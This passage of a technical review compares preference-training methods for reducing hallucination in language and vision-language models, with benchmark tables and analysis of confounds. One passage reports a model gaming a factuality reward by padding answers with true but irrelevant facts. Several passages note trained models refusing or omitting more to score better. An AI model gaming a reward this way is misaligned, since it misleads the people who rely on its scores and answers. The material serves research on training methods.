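| GRPO, two passes | 6.75 | 4.8 | 51.2 | −3.83 |
| HALVA | 9.08 | 5.7 | 52.9 | −7.36 |
| OViP, one pass | 9.58 | 4.0 | 51.1 | +0.88 |
| OViP, two passes | 10.00 | 4.0 | 51.6 | −1.01 |
| OPA-DPO | −5.60 | 2.4 | 45.2 | −11.82 |

The last column adds up the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on four tests of general visual ability.

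Iterative DPO scored slightly below DPO on stored pairs, so a single refresh between passes did not help here. OViP did much better than both, but it differs from them in several ways at once. It samples throughout training, uses a different judge and selection rule from the stored dataset, and adds the loss that compares real with synthetic images.

HALVA's score makes the benefit of refreshing less clear. HALVA trains on a fixed set of correct answers and copies of them with errors inserted, yet its HRI is only half a point below OViP's after one pass. Its descriptions contain more hallucinated objects than OViP's, as its higher CHAIR score shows, but they also cover more of each image. Its main disadvantage is a 7.36-point drop on the general tests.

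HRI also gives the benchmarks very unequal weight. One extra point on Object HalBench adds 1.12 to the index, but one on LLaVA-Bench adds only 0.54. OViP leads GRPO by 2.83, and 2.38 of that comes from LLaVA-Bench. That benchmark has 60 questions, and OViP's score on it fell from 63.1 to 60.9 during its second pass. Still, the ranking does not depend on using OViP as the reference. If $r_i$ is instead the best score any trained 7-billion-parameter model achieved on each benchmark, OViP after one pass scores 6.7, HALVA 5.9, GRPO 4.9, DPO 1.9, iterative DPO 1.5 and OPA-DPO −2.1.

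With the 13-billion-parameter model, OViP scored 5.25 after one pass and 8.02 after two, compared with 2.42 for DPO on stored pairs and 4.96 for GRPO after two passes. The reference scores differ for this model, so these values are not comparable with those in the table.

### Online and offline training with the same loss

Liu and colleagues ran a more informative test that compared offline and online training with the same loss. For offline training, the original model generated the responses beforehand, and the researchers filtered them into pairs. For online training, the current policy generated them as training went on. After one pass, online training scored at least 4 HRI points higher than offline training, both with ordinary DPO and with OViP's loss. It also did better on every individual benchmark.

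A lead of 4 points, spread evenly over the five benchmarks, corresponds to about 0.8 points of F1 on AMBER descriptions, 0.7 on Object HalBench, 0.8 on the yes-or-no questions, 0.3 on MMHal-Bench and 1.5 on LLaVA-Bench. Each gain is modest, but chance is a less likely explanation when all five agree. Repeated training runs would give better evidence.

This is the strongest result in favour of refreshing on image tasks, because both runs used the same loss and the same source of responses. But the online run refreshed the preferred responses as well as the negatives. Its preferred responses could improve along with the policy, while the offline run kept using the original model's best samples. The 4-point lead may come from fresher negatives, better preferred responses or both.

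Liu and colleagues also continued training for a second pass. HRI kept improving for the online methods, which sample continuously, but declined for all the others, most severely for the one that used an existing external dataset. The researchers attribute the decline of DPO on stored samples to a growing mismatch between the samples and the model. Repetition is another possible cause, since a second pass over stored data trains on the same pairs again. It is probably not the only cause, because HRI apparently also declined for iterative training, which used new responses in its second pass.

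In the researchers' tests of different losses, one refresh coincided with better results. Ordinary DPO gave an HRI of −2.29 when it used pairs that the original model had generated just before training, and 4.56 when the researchers first trained the model with DPO on existing data and then sampled 4,730 new pairs from it. (Both figures use slightly different reference scores from the main results.) However, the second model had an extra stage of training, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled its new responses in place of the smaller judge, so the improvement may have little to do with the age of the negatives.

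### Replacing only the preferred responses

Yu and colleagues compared "on-policy" and "off-policy" pairs that differ only in their preferred responses, which are the policy's own samples in the on-policy set and reference answers in the off-policy set. Both sets use the same negatives, which the policy generated after a first round of training.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, sentence-level CHAIR | MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate |
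|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.00 | 61% |
| After the first round | 48.67 | 50% |
| After a second round, off-policy | 24.33 | 48% |
| After a second round, on-policy | 13.67 | 34% |

The gap between the two second rounds is 32 of the 300 descriptions, which is large given that only the preferred responses changed. This suggests that preferred responses could explain part of the online advantage that Liu and colleagues measured.

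The first round and the off-policy second round both paired reference answers with the model's own hallucinations, but the second round used newer ones. The first round lowered CHAIR by about 6 points, and the second lowered it by another 24. The larger drop may not be due to the newer negatives, because the training settings were also very different. The first round made one pass at a peak learning rate of 0.00001, while the second made five passes at a fifth of that rate, with a different selection of prompts. A proper control would repeat the second round with the negatives from the first. On MMHal-Bench, the off-policy round barely changed the hallucination rate and slightly lowered the average grade, from 2.53 to 2.40.

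### POVID's real-time stage

Zhou and colleagues tested POVID's two kinds of negative separately and together. Of the two, only the noisy-image negatives come from the current policy.

| Negatives | Captions with a hallucinated object | POPE | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 66.8% | 85.90 | 2.42 |
| Errors written by GPT-4V | 39.6% | 86.04 | 2.65 |
| Errors from noisy images | 50.4% | 85.19 | 2.54 |
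| Both | 31.8% | 86.90 | 2.69 |

Adding the real-time stage to training on GPT-4V's errors lowered the share of captions with a hallucination by another 7.8 percentage points. But this stage also adds a fourth training pass, so the gain could come from the extra training, the new kind of error or how recently the errors were generated. Zhou and colleagues could have separated these explanations by running a fourth pass on GPT-4V's errors and, in a separate run, on stored noisy-image errors. They also did not report coverage, so some of the improvement may come from captions that mention less.

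Later evaluations differ on how well POVID works. Yang and colleagues tested the released model on AMBER and found that the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object barely fell, from 34.7% to 34.3%, while Nam and Jeong report a drop from 36.8% to 28.7%. On Object HalBench, Yang and colleagues found a drop from 55.7% to 50.7%, and Nam and Jeong found a drop from 51.3% to 31.6%. Comparing scores from different papers is risky when evaluations of one method differ this much.

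When Amirloo and colleagues added POVID's noisy-image negatives to GPT-4V's negatives in training LLaVA-1.6-7B, object recall fell from 71.8 to 69.4, and the MMHal-Bench grade dropped, as described earlier. BDHS negatives raised recall to about 75 in the same setting. Generating negatives during training is therefore not enough if the errors are poor examples.

### The dispute over omissions

OPA-DPO has one of the lowest CHAIR scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B, yet Liu and colleagues give it an HRI of −5.60, which implies that training made the model worse. Both results can be right, because the two F1 scores in HRI count omissions and CHAIR does not.

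Breaking the index down shows where the negative score comes from:

| Benchmark | Untrained | OPA-DPO | Contribution to HRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER descriptions, F1 | 65.0 | 61.8 | −3.1 |
| MMHal-Bench, grade | 1.90 | 2.78 | +2.3 |
| Object HalBench, F1 | 72.4 | 63.3 | −10.3 |
| LLaVA-Bench, grade | 57.2 | 64.8 | +4.1 |
| AMBER yes-or-no questions, F1 | 85.5 | 86.7 | +1.3 |

OPA-DPO improved the scores on three of the five benchmarks and had the highest MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench grades of all the trained 7-billion-parameter models. On Object HalBench, the share of responses with a hallucinated object fell from 51.4% to 6.4%, but the model left out so many real objects that F1 dropped by 9.1 points. HRI magnifies this drop because OViP, which sets the scale, gained only 1.8 points on the same benchmark.

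Yang and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off. In their own evaluation on AMBER, coverage fell from 51.6 to 47.9 while CHAIR fell from 7.7 to 2.2. They describe the trained model as slightly conservative, in that it avoids uncertain claims but omits some ambiguous details. Yu and colleagues report coverage of 45.5 for the same method, so coverage fell in all three evaluations.

The loss of coverage occurred during DPO. The preliminary fine-tuning on corrected responses had raised coverage to 52.8 and lowered CHAIR to 5.6, but DPO then reduced coverage to 47.9. Without the fine-tuning, DPO reduced it to 48.0. The negatives were equally old in both runs, so this comparison cannot show whether fresher ones would have preserved more detail.

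The model also became more reluctant to confirm objects when asked about them directly. On 3,000 difficult POPE questions, Yang and colleagues found that precision, the share of "yes" answers that were correct, rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, while overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. If half the questions concern objects that are present, as POPE is designed, these figures imply that the share of present objects the model recognised fell from 80% to 68%, and the share of absent objects it wrongly confirmed fell from about 10% to 3%. The change therefore goes beyond a preference for shorter descriptions. Extra caution does not always lower performance, however, since the model's score on AMBER's yes-or-no questions improved.

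Liu and colleagues argue that leaving an object out of a description is effectively the same as assuming it does not exist. This is reasonable if the prompt asks for everything in the image, or if the reader cannot see the image and relies on the description. But a description that doesn't mention a dog contains no false claim about dogs, and in a short summary, leaving the dog out may be the right choice. The reader can also ask about something that was omitted, but may not notice that an object was invented.

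F1 gives equal weight to precision (here, the share of mentioned objects that are in the image) and coverage, while $F_{0.5}$ treats precision as twice as important. In Liu and colleagues' AMBER results, the untrained model has an $F_{0.5}$ of 79.3 and OPA-DPO has 79.2. OViP scores 81.7 after one pass, and it also improves on the untrained model under F1.

AMBER is also biased, because it detects objects by comparing words with a predefined list. In one example from Liu and colleagues, it counted the word "vehicles" as a hallucination although the description was correct. They found that such mistakes become more common as descriptions grow more varied and informative. CHAIR may therefore exaggerate the advantage of cautious models.

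Online training with DPO alone kept AMBER coverage above 50, which Liu and colleagues contrast with the lower coverage in earlier studies that used similar data. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refreshing, because OViP's judge can also penalise missing objects. New samples protect coverage only if pairs are selected in a way that favours it. RLAIF-V also refreshes its data, but its judge looks for false claims, and in the same evaluation its F1 on Object HalBench fell from 72.4 to 69.8 despite far fewer hallucinations.

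### Newer vision-language models

Most of these experiments used LLaVA-1.5, which hallucinates often enough to leave much room for improvement. In 2026, Nam and Jeong also applied ViPSy to four newer models. The table gives the average of five hallucination measures from Object HalBench and AMBER; lower scores are better.

| Model | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
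| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.24 | 3.72 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.48 | 8.16 | 14% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 6.66 | 5.84 | 12% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.66 | 6.78 | 22% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 11.52 | 8.70 | 24% |

All four newer models made fewer errors, and their average scores on three general visual benchmarks rose. But the reductions in errors were much smaller than for LLaVA-1.5-7B, even as a share of the errors each model started with, so the large gains on the older model are a poor guide to what a developer could expect today. The average also leaves out coverage, so we can't tell from these figures whether the models became more cautious.

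ViPSy builds its pairs once, so these runs do not test refreshing, but one ablation on LLaVA-1.5-7B suggests how much a stored set can achieve. Before training, the model wrote several responses without a list of shared objects as a hint, and a judge picked the best and worst. Training on these pairs cut the average from 25.24 to 7.14. Refreshing is worthwhile on these measures only if it improves on such a set, and few of the comparisons above include one.

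### What each comparison changed

The table shows how the two sides of each comparison differ. "Source" means the model or method that produced the negatives, and "timing" means when it produced them.

| Comparison | Preferred responses | Source of negatives | Timing of negatives | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amirloo and colleagues: stored or refreshed BDHS | Same | Same | Changed | Possibly training settings |
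| Amirloo and colleagues: stored pairs or online DPO | Changed | Changed | Changed | Judge |
| Liu and colleagues: offline or online, same loss | Changed | Same | Changed | None reported |
| Liu and colleagues: DPO on stored pairs or OViP | Changed | Changed | Changed | Judge and image loss |
| Yu and colleagues: off-policy or on-policy pairs | Changed | Same | Same | None reported |
| Zhou and colleagues: without or with the real-time stage | Same | Changed | Changed | One more training pass |
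| Yang and colleagues: without or with fine-tuning before DPO | Same | Same | Same | Fine-tuning and reference model |
| Nam and Jeong: other models' responses or the model's own | Changed | Changed | Same | None reported |

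## Experiments on text, and cases where fixed data does better

Experiments on text also leave open how much fresh negatives contribute on their own, because none of those below both refreshes only the negatives and has a judge confirm that they are hallucinated. In a study of long factual answers, training on stored pairs gave almost the same factual precision as online training. In general chat, weaker models often learned more from other models' stored responses than from their own samples. All the trained models have 1 to 32 billion parameters.

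### Stored pairs against online training

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write out its reasoning before giving a long factual answer. They first fine-tuned it on the most accurate of ten responses to each of 3,000 prompts. They then trained the fine-tuned model in two ways on another 4,000 prompts.

For the offline version, they sampled ten responses to each prompt in advance and paired the two that differed most in factual precision. The gap had to exceed 10 percentage points, and their lengths could differ by at most about 10%. This gave 3,700 pairs. Without the length limit, DPO tended to teach the model to write shorter responses. The sampled responses probably came from the model before fine-tuning, so some of the negatives may have been stale by the first DPO update.

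The online version used GRPO with four new responses per prompt. Its reward was the response's precision, plus 0.1 if a judge model preferred the response to one from the original model. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. Win rates compare each model with the original, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
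| Fine-tuning only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then offline DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| The same, rewarding precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| The same, rewarding precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |

Offline DPO came within 0.3 points of GRPO on precision and led on three of the six benchmarks, but GRPO's answers were more detailed and useful. They contained more supported claims on every benchmark. GPT-4o preferred them to the original model's answers slightly more often than not, but it usually preferred the original model's answers to the DPO model's.

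Much of that advantage comes from the reward. Chen and colleagues chose the DPO pairs for precision alone, so the fairest comparison is with the GRPO run that rewarded only precision. That run beat DPO by 1.9 points of precision, about four supported claims and 5.7 points of win rate, whereas the main GRPO run's lead in win rate was 16.6 points. The remaining advantage may come from fresh samples, from GRPO's use of all four responses instead of two, or from both. An online DPO run with the same fact-checker would have helped separate these two explanations, especially since Lanchantin and colleagues found online DPO and GRPO about equally good in mathematics.

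The last row of the table shows how a policy can exploit a factuality judge. It has the highest precision and the most supported claims, but the lowest win rate. The model had padded its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. When the researchers asked an early version who Leon Wildes is, it called him an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, then listed correct facts about immigration law. A refreshed DPO dataset would have the same weakness if its judge only counted true claims, since the padded answer would become the preferred response.

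Answers grew longer early in GRPO training and then levelled off, but length alone is a poor measure of detail here. The original model averaged 23.5 supported and 22.1 unsupported claims per answer. The main GRPO model averaged 29.0 and 10.8, so it made fewer claims in total but more supported ones.

### Why checking facts slows refreshing down

The fact-checker in these experiments, VeriScore, works in three steps.

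1. A language model goes through the response sentence by sentence and extracts every claim that one could verify.
2. A search engine looks for evidence on each claim.
3. A language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

The sentence "Yo-Yo Ma, a renowned flutist, was born in Paris in 1955" contains three claims, two of which are true, so its precision is 67%. Checking an answer with 40 claims takes 40 searches and 40 verdicts, in addition to extracting the claims.

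The original program takes about two minutes to check a response. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the searches and model calls in parallel. Checking four responses to each of 4,000 prompts, one at a time, would take 22 days at the original speed and 22 hours at the new one. The faster version needed 32 GPUs for checking and another 40 for training and generation, while offline DPO trained on 16.

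The stored dataset required more checks, about 40,000, because it started from ten responses per prompt. But a developer can run those checks at any time before training and reuse the results for other models. In an online run, training has to wait for each batch of checks.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, move the slow part out of the training loop. Before training, the original model answers each question eight times, and a verifier checks the claims against Wikipedia. The important supported claims form a checklist for the question. Supported and refuted claims together train a small model that scores the truth of a claim without searching. During online training, one part of the reward is the share of the checklist that a new response covers correctly:

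$$
R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{N_{\text{consistent}}}{N_{\text{consistent}} + N_{\text{contradictory}} + N_{\text{missing}}}
$$

If a response gets six of ten checklist facts right, contradicts one and omits three, it scores 0.6. A second part of the score counts only the seven facts the response addresses, which gives 0.86. The small model scores all the claims, including those outside the checklist.

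This design keeps the responses fresh and guards against omissions. But the small model learned only from the original model's claims, so, like Yu and colleagues' classifier, it may be unreliable on the new errors that refreshing should reveal.

### Feedback on single statements

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, have the policy check its own responses instead of using a separate judge model. In their method, RLFH, the current policy extracts the statements from its response and compares each with retrieved Wikipedia passages. It gives each statement one of five labels, from correct to wrong, with separate labels for hedged and unverifiable statements, and rates how informative the statement is. The labels and ratings become rewards at the end of each statement and sentence, and PPO, a reinforcement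 learning algorithm, uses them to update the policy.

RLFH doesn't use preference pairs, so it has no negatives in the DPO sense. Wen and colleagues nevertheless compared it with offline DPO on pairs built using Tian and colleagues' method. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured factual precision on two sets of questions and one set of biographies. They also tested coarser rewards.

| Training | Average factual precision |
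|---|---|
| None | 0.639 |
| Offline DPO | 0.645 |
| Offline fine-tuning | 0.653 |
| RLFH, one reward per response | 0.647 |
| RLFH, one reward per sentence | 0.669 |
| RLFH, one reward per statement | 0.686 |

RLFH's lead over offline DPO almost disappears when each response receives a single reward. In this setup, showing the model where the error was helped much more than using recently sampled errors. DPO also has only one preference label for each pair of responses. That label is more specific when the responses differ in a single claim, but training on very similar responses may also raise the risk of likelihood displacement.

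After RLFH training, Qwen2.5-7B also answered fewer of the biography prompts (59%, down from 73%), and the precision score excludes prompts that a model declines. Llama's response rate on the questions did not fall.

Refreshing the judge had no clear benefit. For Qwen2.5-7B, a frozen copy of the original model gave the same average precision as the constantly updated judge (0.668). For Llama, the updated judge did slightly better, at 0.686 against 0.675. The choice of frozen judge had a larger effect on the amount of detail. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the number of correct facts in Llama's biographies fell from 17.7 to 6.8, although average precision rose to 0.679.

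### F-DPO and its fixed hallucinations

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, greatly reduced hallucination without sampling negatives from the model being trained. Their method, F-DPO, uses 45,000 stored pairs. In 20,000 of them, the preferred response is factual and the negative is hallucinated. The pairs come partly from an existing preference dataset and partly from a language model that rewrote correct answers to include two or three subtle errors. In the remaining pairs, both responses are factual or both are hallucinated.

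F-DPO changes ordinary DPO in two ways. If the original annotators preferred a hallucinated response to a factual one, F-DPO swaps the two. It also subtracts a constant from the implicit reward margin $m$ of each pair that contrasts a factual response with a hallucinated one:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(m - \beta\lambda\,\Delta h\big)
$$

Here $\Delta h$ is 1 for such a pair and 0 for all others, and $\lambda$ is 100 in the main experiments.

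With $\beta = 0.1$, the constant is 10. The sigmoid factor then starts at almost 1 instead of 0.5, and at a margin of 3 it is still 0.999, compared with 0.05 in ordinary DPO. F-DPO therefore keeps training at nearly full strength against negatives that the policy may have stopped generating long ago, which is the opposite of what CW-DPO and Gate-DPO do.

This did no visible harm. Qwen3-8B hallucinated in 42.4% of its answers to held-out prompts before training and in 30.2% after ordinary DPO. Swapping the wrongly ordered pairs reduced that to 28.0%, the constant alone to 15.0%, and both together to 8.4%. Helpfulness on the same prompts also improved. However, the learning rate was low, so the policy may not have changed enough for squeezing to matter. The researchers also did not measure which outputs gained probability.

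There are two reasons to read the 8.4% with caution. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the trained model may partly have learned that judge's preferences, although the judge's scores did correlate at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample. The scores also reflect more than factual accuracy. In one published example, an answer that complied with a request to bypass encryption received 1 out of 10 for factuality, while a refusal received 9.

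The improvement didn't carry over to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, where Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%, or from about 14 answers to 24. Before training, Qwen3-8B hallucinated more than twice as often as the older Qwen2-7B on the held-out prompts (42.4% against 18.2%), but slightly less often on AlpacaEval. Part of its large improvement on the held-out prompts may therefore have come from a better response format or more refusals. F-DPO lowered the held-out rate in six of the study's seven models and raised it in Gemma-2-2B, from 9.8% to 11.6%.

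### What a refreshed version of F-DPO could have shown

Chaduvula and colleagues did not include a run with refreshed negatives. Two extra runs with the same prompts, preferred responses and loss would have made the study much more informative. One would use hallucinated responses that the original Qwen3-8B wrote before training as negatives, and the other would use hallucinated responses from the current policy. Comparing the synthetic errors with the model's own stored errors would show the effect of the source, and comparing the stored errors with the refreshed ones would show the effect of age.

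Early in training, the refreshed run would probably have had little advantage, because the model's common errors would also have been common in the stored samples. Refreshing might have helped more later. The remaining 8.4% of bad answers may contain errors that the rewriting model never inserted, and if so, fresh negatives should reduce them further. But if most of the gain came from the preferred responses, all three runs would have ended up close together.

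Qwen2.5-14B hallucinated in 5.0% of answers after training on a quarter of the data, and in 1.2% after training on either half or all of it. This suggests that adding more pairs of the same kind had stopped helping. But the published rates are consistent with a test of 500 prompts, where 1.2% is only six answers, so a better method would have had almost no room to show an improvement.

A refreshed run would also have needed more samples to find each hallucinated negative as the hallucination rate fell. At a rate of 42.4%, a developer needs two to three samples on average to find one hallucinated response, and at 8.4% about 12. For Qwen2.5-14B, whose rate in the main results fell from 7.2% to 0.8%, the number rises from 14 to 125. The judge that labelled the training data was stricter than the one used to measure these rates and also rejected vague or incomplete answers. A developer using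 it would have found negatives sooner, but many of them would not have been hallucinations.

### Diversity first, then quality

Experiments on general preference training are only indirect evidence, because they measure how much a judge likes a model's answers overall. But some test the timing of on-policy data more carefully than the factuality studies do. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* compares stored and on-policy pairs over two rounds of DPO. The stored responses came from UltraFeedback, which collected them from many models, and the on-policy responses came from the policy at the start of each round. The same preference model ranked the responses in both sets. The table shows the change in AlpacaEval win rate over one round, in percentage points.

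| Starting point | Pairs in this round | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Stored | +3.1 | +12.7 | +0.2 |
| Original model | On-policy | +9.5 | +5.6 | −1.6 |
| After a stored round | Stored | +0.1 | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| After a stored round | On-policy | +12.8 | +12.5 | −1.1 |
| After an on-policy round | Stored | +2.3 | +8.5 | +1.5 |
| After an on-policy round | On-policy | +10.5 | +5.5 | +1.3 |

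Llama-3 always gained more from its own (on-policy) samples, while Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, always did better with stored pairs. Zephyr did better with stored pairs in the first round and on-policy samples in the second. Its win rate rose from 8.1% to 33.3% in that order, but only to 19.2% with two on-policy rounds.

The researchers explain this with two stages. At first, a model has learned little about what people prefer and seldom produces a good answer, so training on comparisons of its own samples doesn't help much, and it needs varied responses from other sources. Once it can write good answers, it benefits more from high-quality responses close to the best it can produce.

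To test whether the quality of the responses mattered, and not only which model wrote them, they also trained Zephyr on samples from Llama-3, which were better than the stored UltraFeedback responses but less varied. In the first round, Zephyr gained 5.4 points from them, about as much as from its own samples. After a first round on stored responses, it gained 8.6 points from the Llama-3 samples, compared with 3.0 from more UltraFeedback pairs and 12.5 from its own samples. Samples from another model therefore provided more than half of the apparent advantage of on-policy data in the second round.

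The same work proposes a test for choosing the data. For each prompt, the preference model compares each of two responses from the policy with each of two stored ones. If the stored responses win more often overall, the developer should train on them. Otherwise, the developer should use the policy's own samples.

The justification starts from an ideal distribution $\pi_G$, in which the probabilities of two responses match how often people prefer one to the other:

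$$
P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1\mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big)
$$

The developer wants responses from whichever source is closer to $\pi_G$. One can measure closeness by how often a source ranks two responses in the same order as the preference model. If each source always gives its own responses a higher probability than the other source's, this agreement rate equals the share of comparisons that its responses win.

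For Llama-3, the policy's responses won between 62% and 69% of comparisons, and for Phi-2 between 23% and 25%. (The paper's caption describes these figures as the stored responses' share, but only the opposite reading fits its algorithm and results.) The test identified the better data in eight of nine cases. The exception was Zephyr after an on-policy round, when Zephyr's own responses won 58% of comparisons but stored pairs gave the larger gain. The researchers attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's responses under a length-controlled comparison. That explanation weakens the case for the test, which was supposed to detect such a difference in quality. The test was also correct for two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. With a different loss, SLiC-HF, it favored an on-policy round that cut Llama-3's win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

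The first stage plausibly applies to hallucination training too, because a model that gets a question wrong every time needs a preferred response from elsewhere. But the test is a poor guide to refreshing negatives. In hallucination data, the stored preferred responses often come from people or stronger models and would win most comparisons, even when the stored negatives paired with them are stale.

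### Mixing two sources

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, asked whether the best source of training responses depends on the task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on responses from UltraFeedback or on its own samples. On AlpacaEval, the model trained on its own samples had a higher win rate in mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (7.0 points), but a lower one in creative writing (2.9 points) and personal recommendations (3.3 points). Response length did not explain this pattern.

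They call the model's own samples on-policy, but the starting model generated all of them before training. Both datasets were therefore fixed, and the experiment tests the effect of the responses' source, not their age.

They then drew responses from both sources with equal probability, keeping the number of pairs the same. Mixing gave the highest AlpacaEval win rate with both models and both datasets.

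| Model and prompts | Other models' responses | Own samples | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tulu-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HelpSteer2 | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

The paper's headline figure, an average gain of 6.03 points over the two single sources, matches only the Tulu results. The average gain is 3.0 points for Llama and 4.5 for both models together.

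Greater variety may explain some of the gain, but the quality of the mixed responses may explain more. When Li and Khashabi made Llama's own samples more varied by raising the temperature from 1 to 3, the win rate fell slightly, from 26.9% to 26.2%, and the samples got worse. The mixed responses also had much higher average scores from the reward model than Llama's own samples at any temperature. Consistent with this, keeping only the best 40% of the UltraFeedback pairs before mixing raised the win rate further.

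A model's own samples might help with factual questions as they do with mathematics, because in both an answer can be wrong regardless of the reader's taste. Long descriptions and biographies also involve open-ended choices about what to include, and other models' responses could supply details that the policy tends to leave out. Mixing the two sources is therefore a reasonable option for hallucination training. The equal split is less likely to carry over, because the best proportion should depend on the quality of each source. In the vision-language experiments of Amirloo and colleagues, mixing helped with one stored dataset and brought no clear benefit with another.

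### Preferred responses and negatives

Pan and colleagues tested their theoretical claim that preferred responses matter more than negatives. They trained Tulu-3-8B on UltraFeedback prompts with five responses each, ranked by a reward model, and changed one side of the pair at a time. In two further runs, they kept the best response as the preferred one and either sampled negatives from the current policy or used none.

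| Preferred response | Negative | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 12.7 | 46.8 |
| Best of five | Worst of five | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| Best of five | Second best | 33.6 | 58.7 |
| Second worst | Worst of five | 25.8 | 56.1 |
| Best of five | Sampled from the current policy | 37.6 | 58.0 |
| Best of five | None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 35.8 | 57.1 |

Replacing the best preferred response with the second worst lowered the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points. Replacing the worst negative with the second best response lowered it by only 2.9, even though this swap changed the average reward-model score more (5.3 points against 4.0). In further runs with identical preferred responses, widening the gap by choosing worse negatives also had a small effect, adding only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

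Of these text experiments, the run with sampled negatives comes closest to refreshing the negatives alone. Compared with the stored worst-of-five negatives, the fresh ones raised the AlpacaEval score by 1.1 points but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 4.2. Scores also fell on three other benchmarks, which cover knowledge, instructions and mathematics. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the fresh negatives did slightly worse on both AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA.

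However, every fresh sample from the policy became a negative, whether it was good or bad, while the stored negatives were the worst of five according to a reward model. Unfiltered samples from the policy contribute nothing on average to the first DPO update, so it is not surprising that this run ended close to ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison shows that old negatives selected by a reward model can be better than unfiltered new ones, but it did not test new negatives selected the same way.

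Negatives appear to matter more for truthfulness than for chat. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best responses reached 35.8 on AlpacaEval, and adding the worst-of-five negatives raised the score by 0.7 points. The same negatives added 5.1 points on TruthfulQA. The two methods used different learning rates, which may explain part of the difference.

In another experiment, Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of a stored dataset with pairs that included the best of eight samples from the starting model. That sample became the preferred response if it scored higher than the stored one, and the negative otherwise. The AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, but TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7. With lower-quality preferred responses, AlpacaEval rose by only 1.9 points, and TruthfulQA hardly changed. Kim, Yun and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they compared fresh pairs with a fixed set.

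This pattern may be due as much to how TruthfulQA is scored as to differences in truthfulness. Pan and colleagues used a version that compares the probabilities a model gives to true and false answers that people wrote in advance. Stored negatives train a model to make other writers' text less likely, which is close to what this test rewards. Training on the policy's own errors could reduce the false statements it makes without much changing the probabilities it gives to the test's answers. A better test would check the claims in answers the models write themselves, as Chen and colleagues did.

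The preferred response should also matter in hallucination training, since its importance follows partly from the DPO loss itself, and Yu and colleagues found that it had a large effect in vision-language models. But the size of the effect in chat is probably a poor guide to its size here. Chat responses range from poor to excellent, whereas the preferred response in a hallucination pair is usually close to correct already. Improving a nearly correct response helps little, and the choice of negative has more influence on which errors the model learns to avoid.
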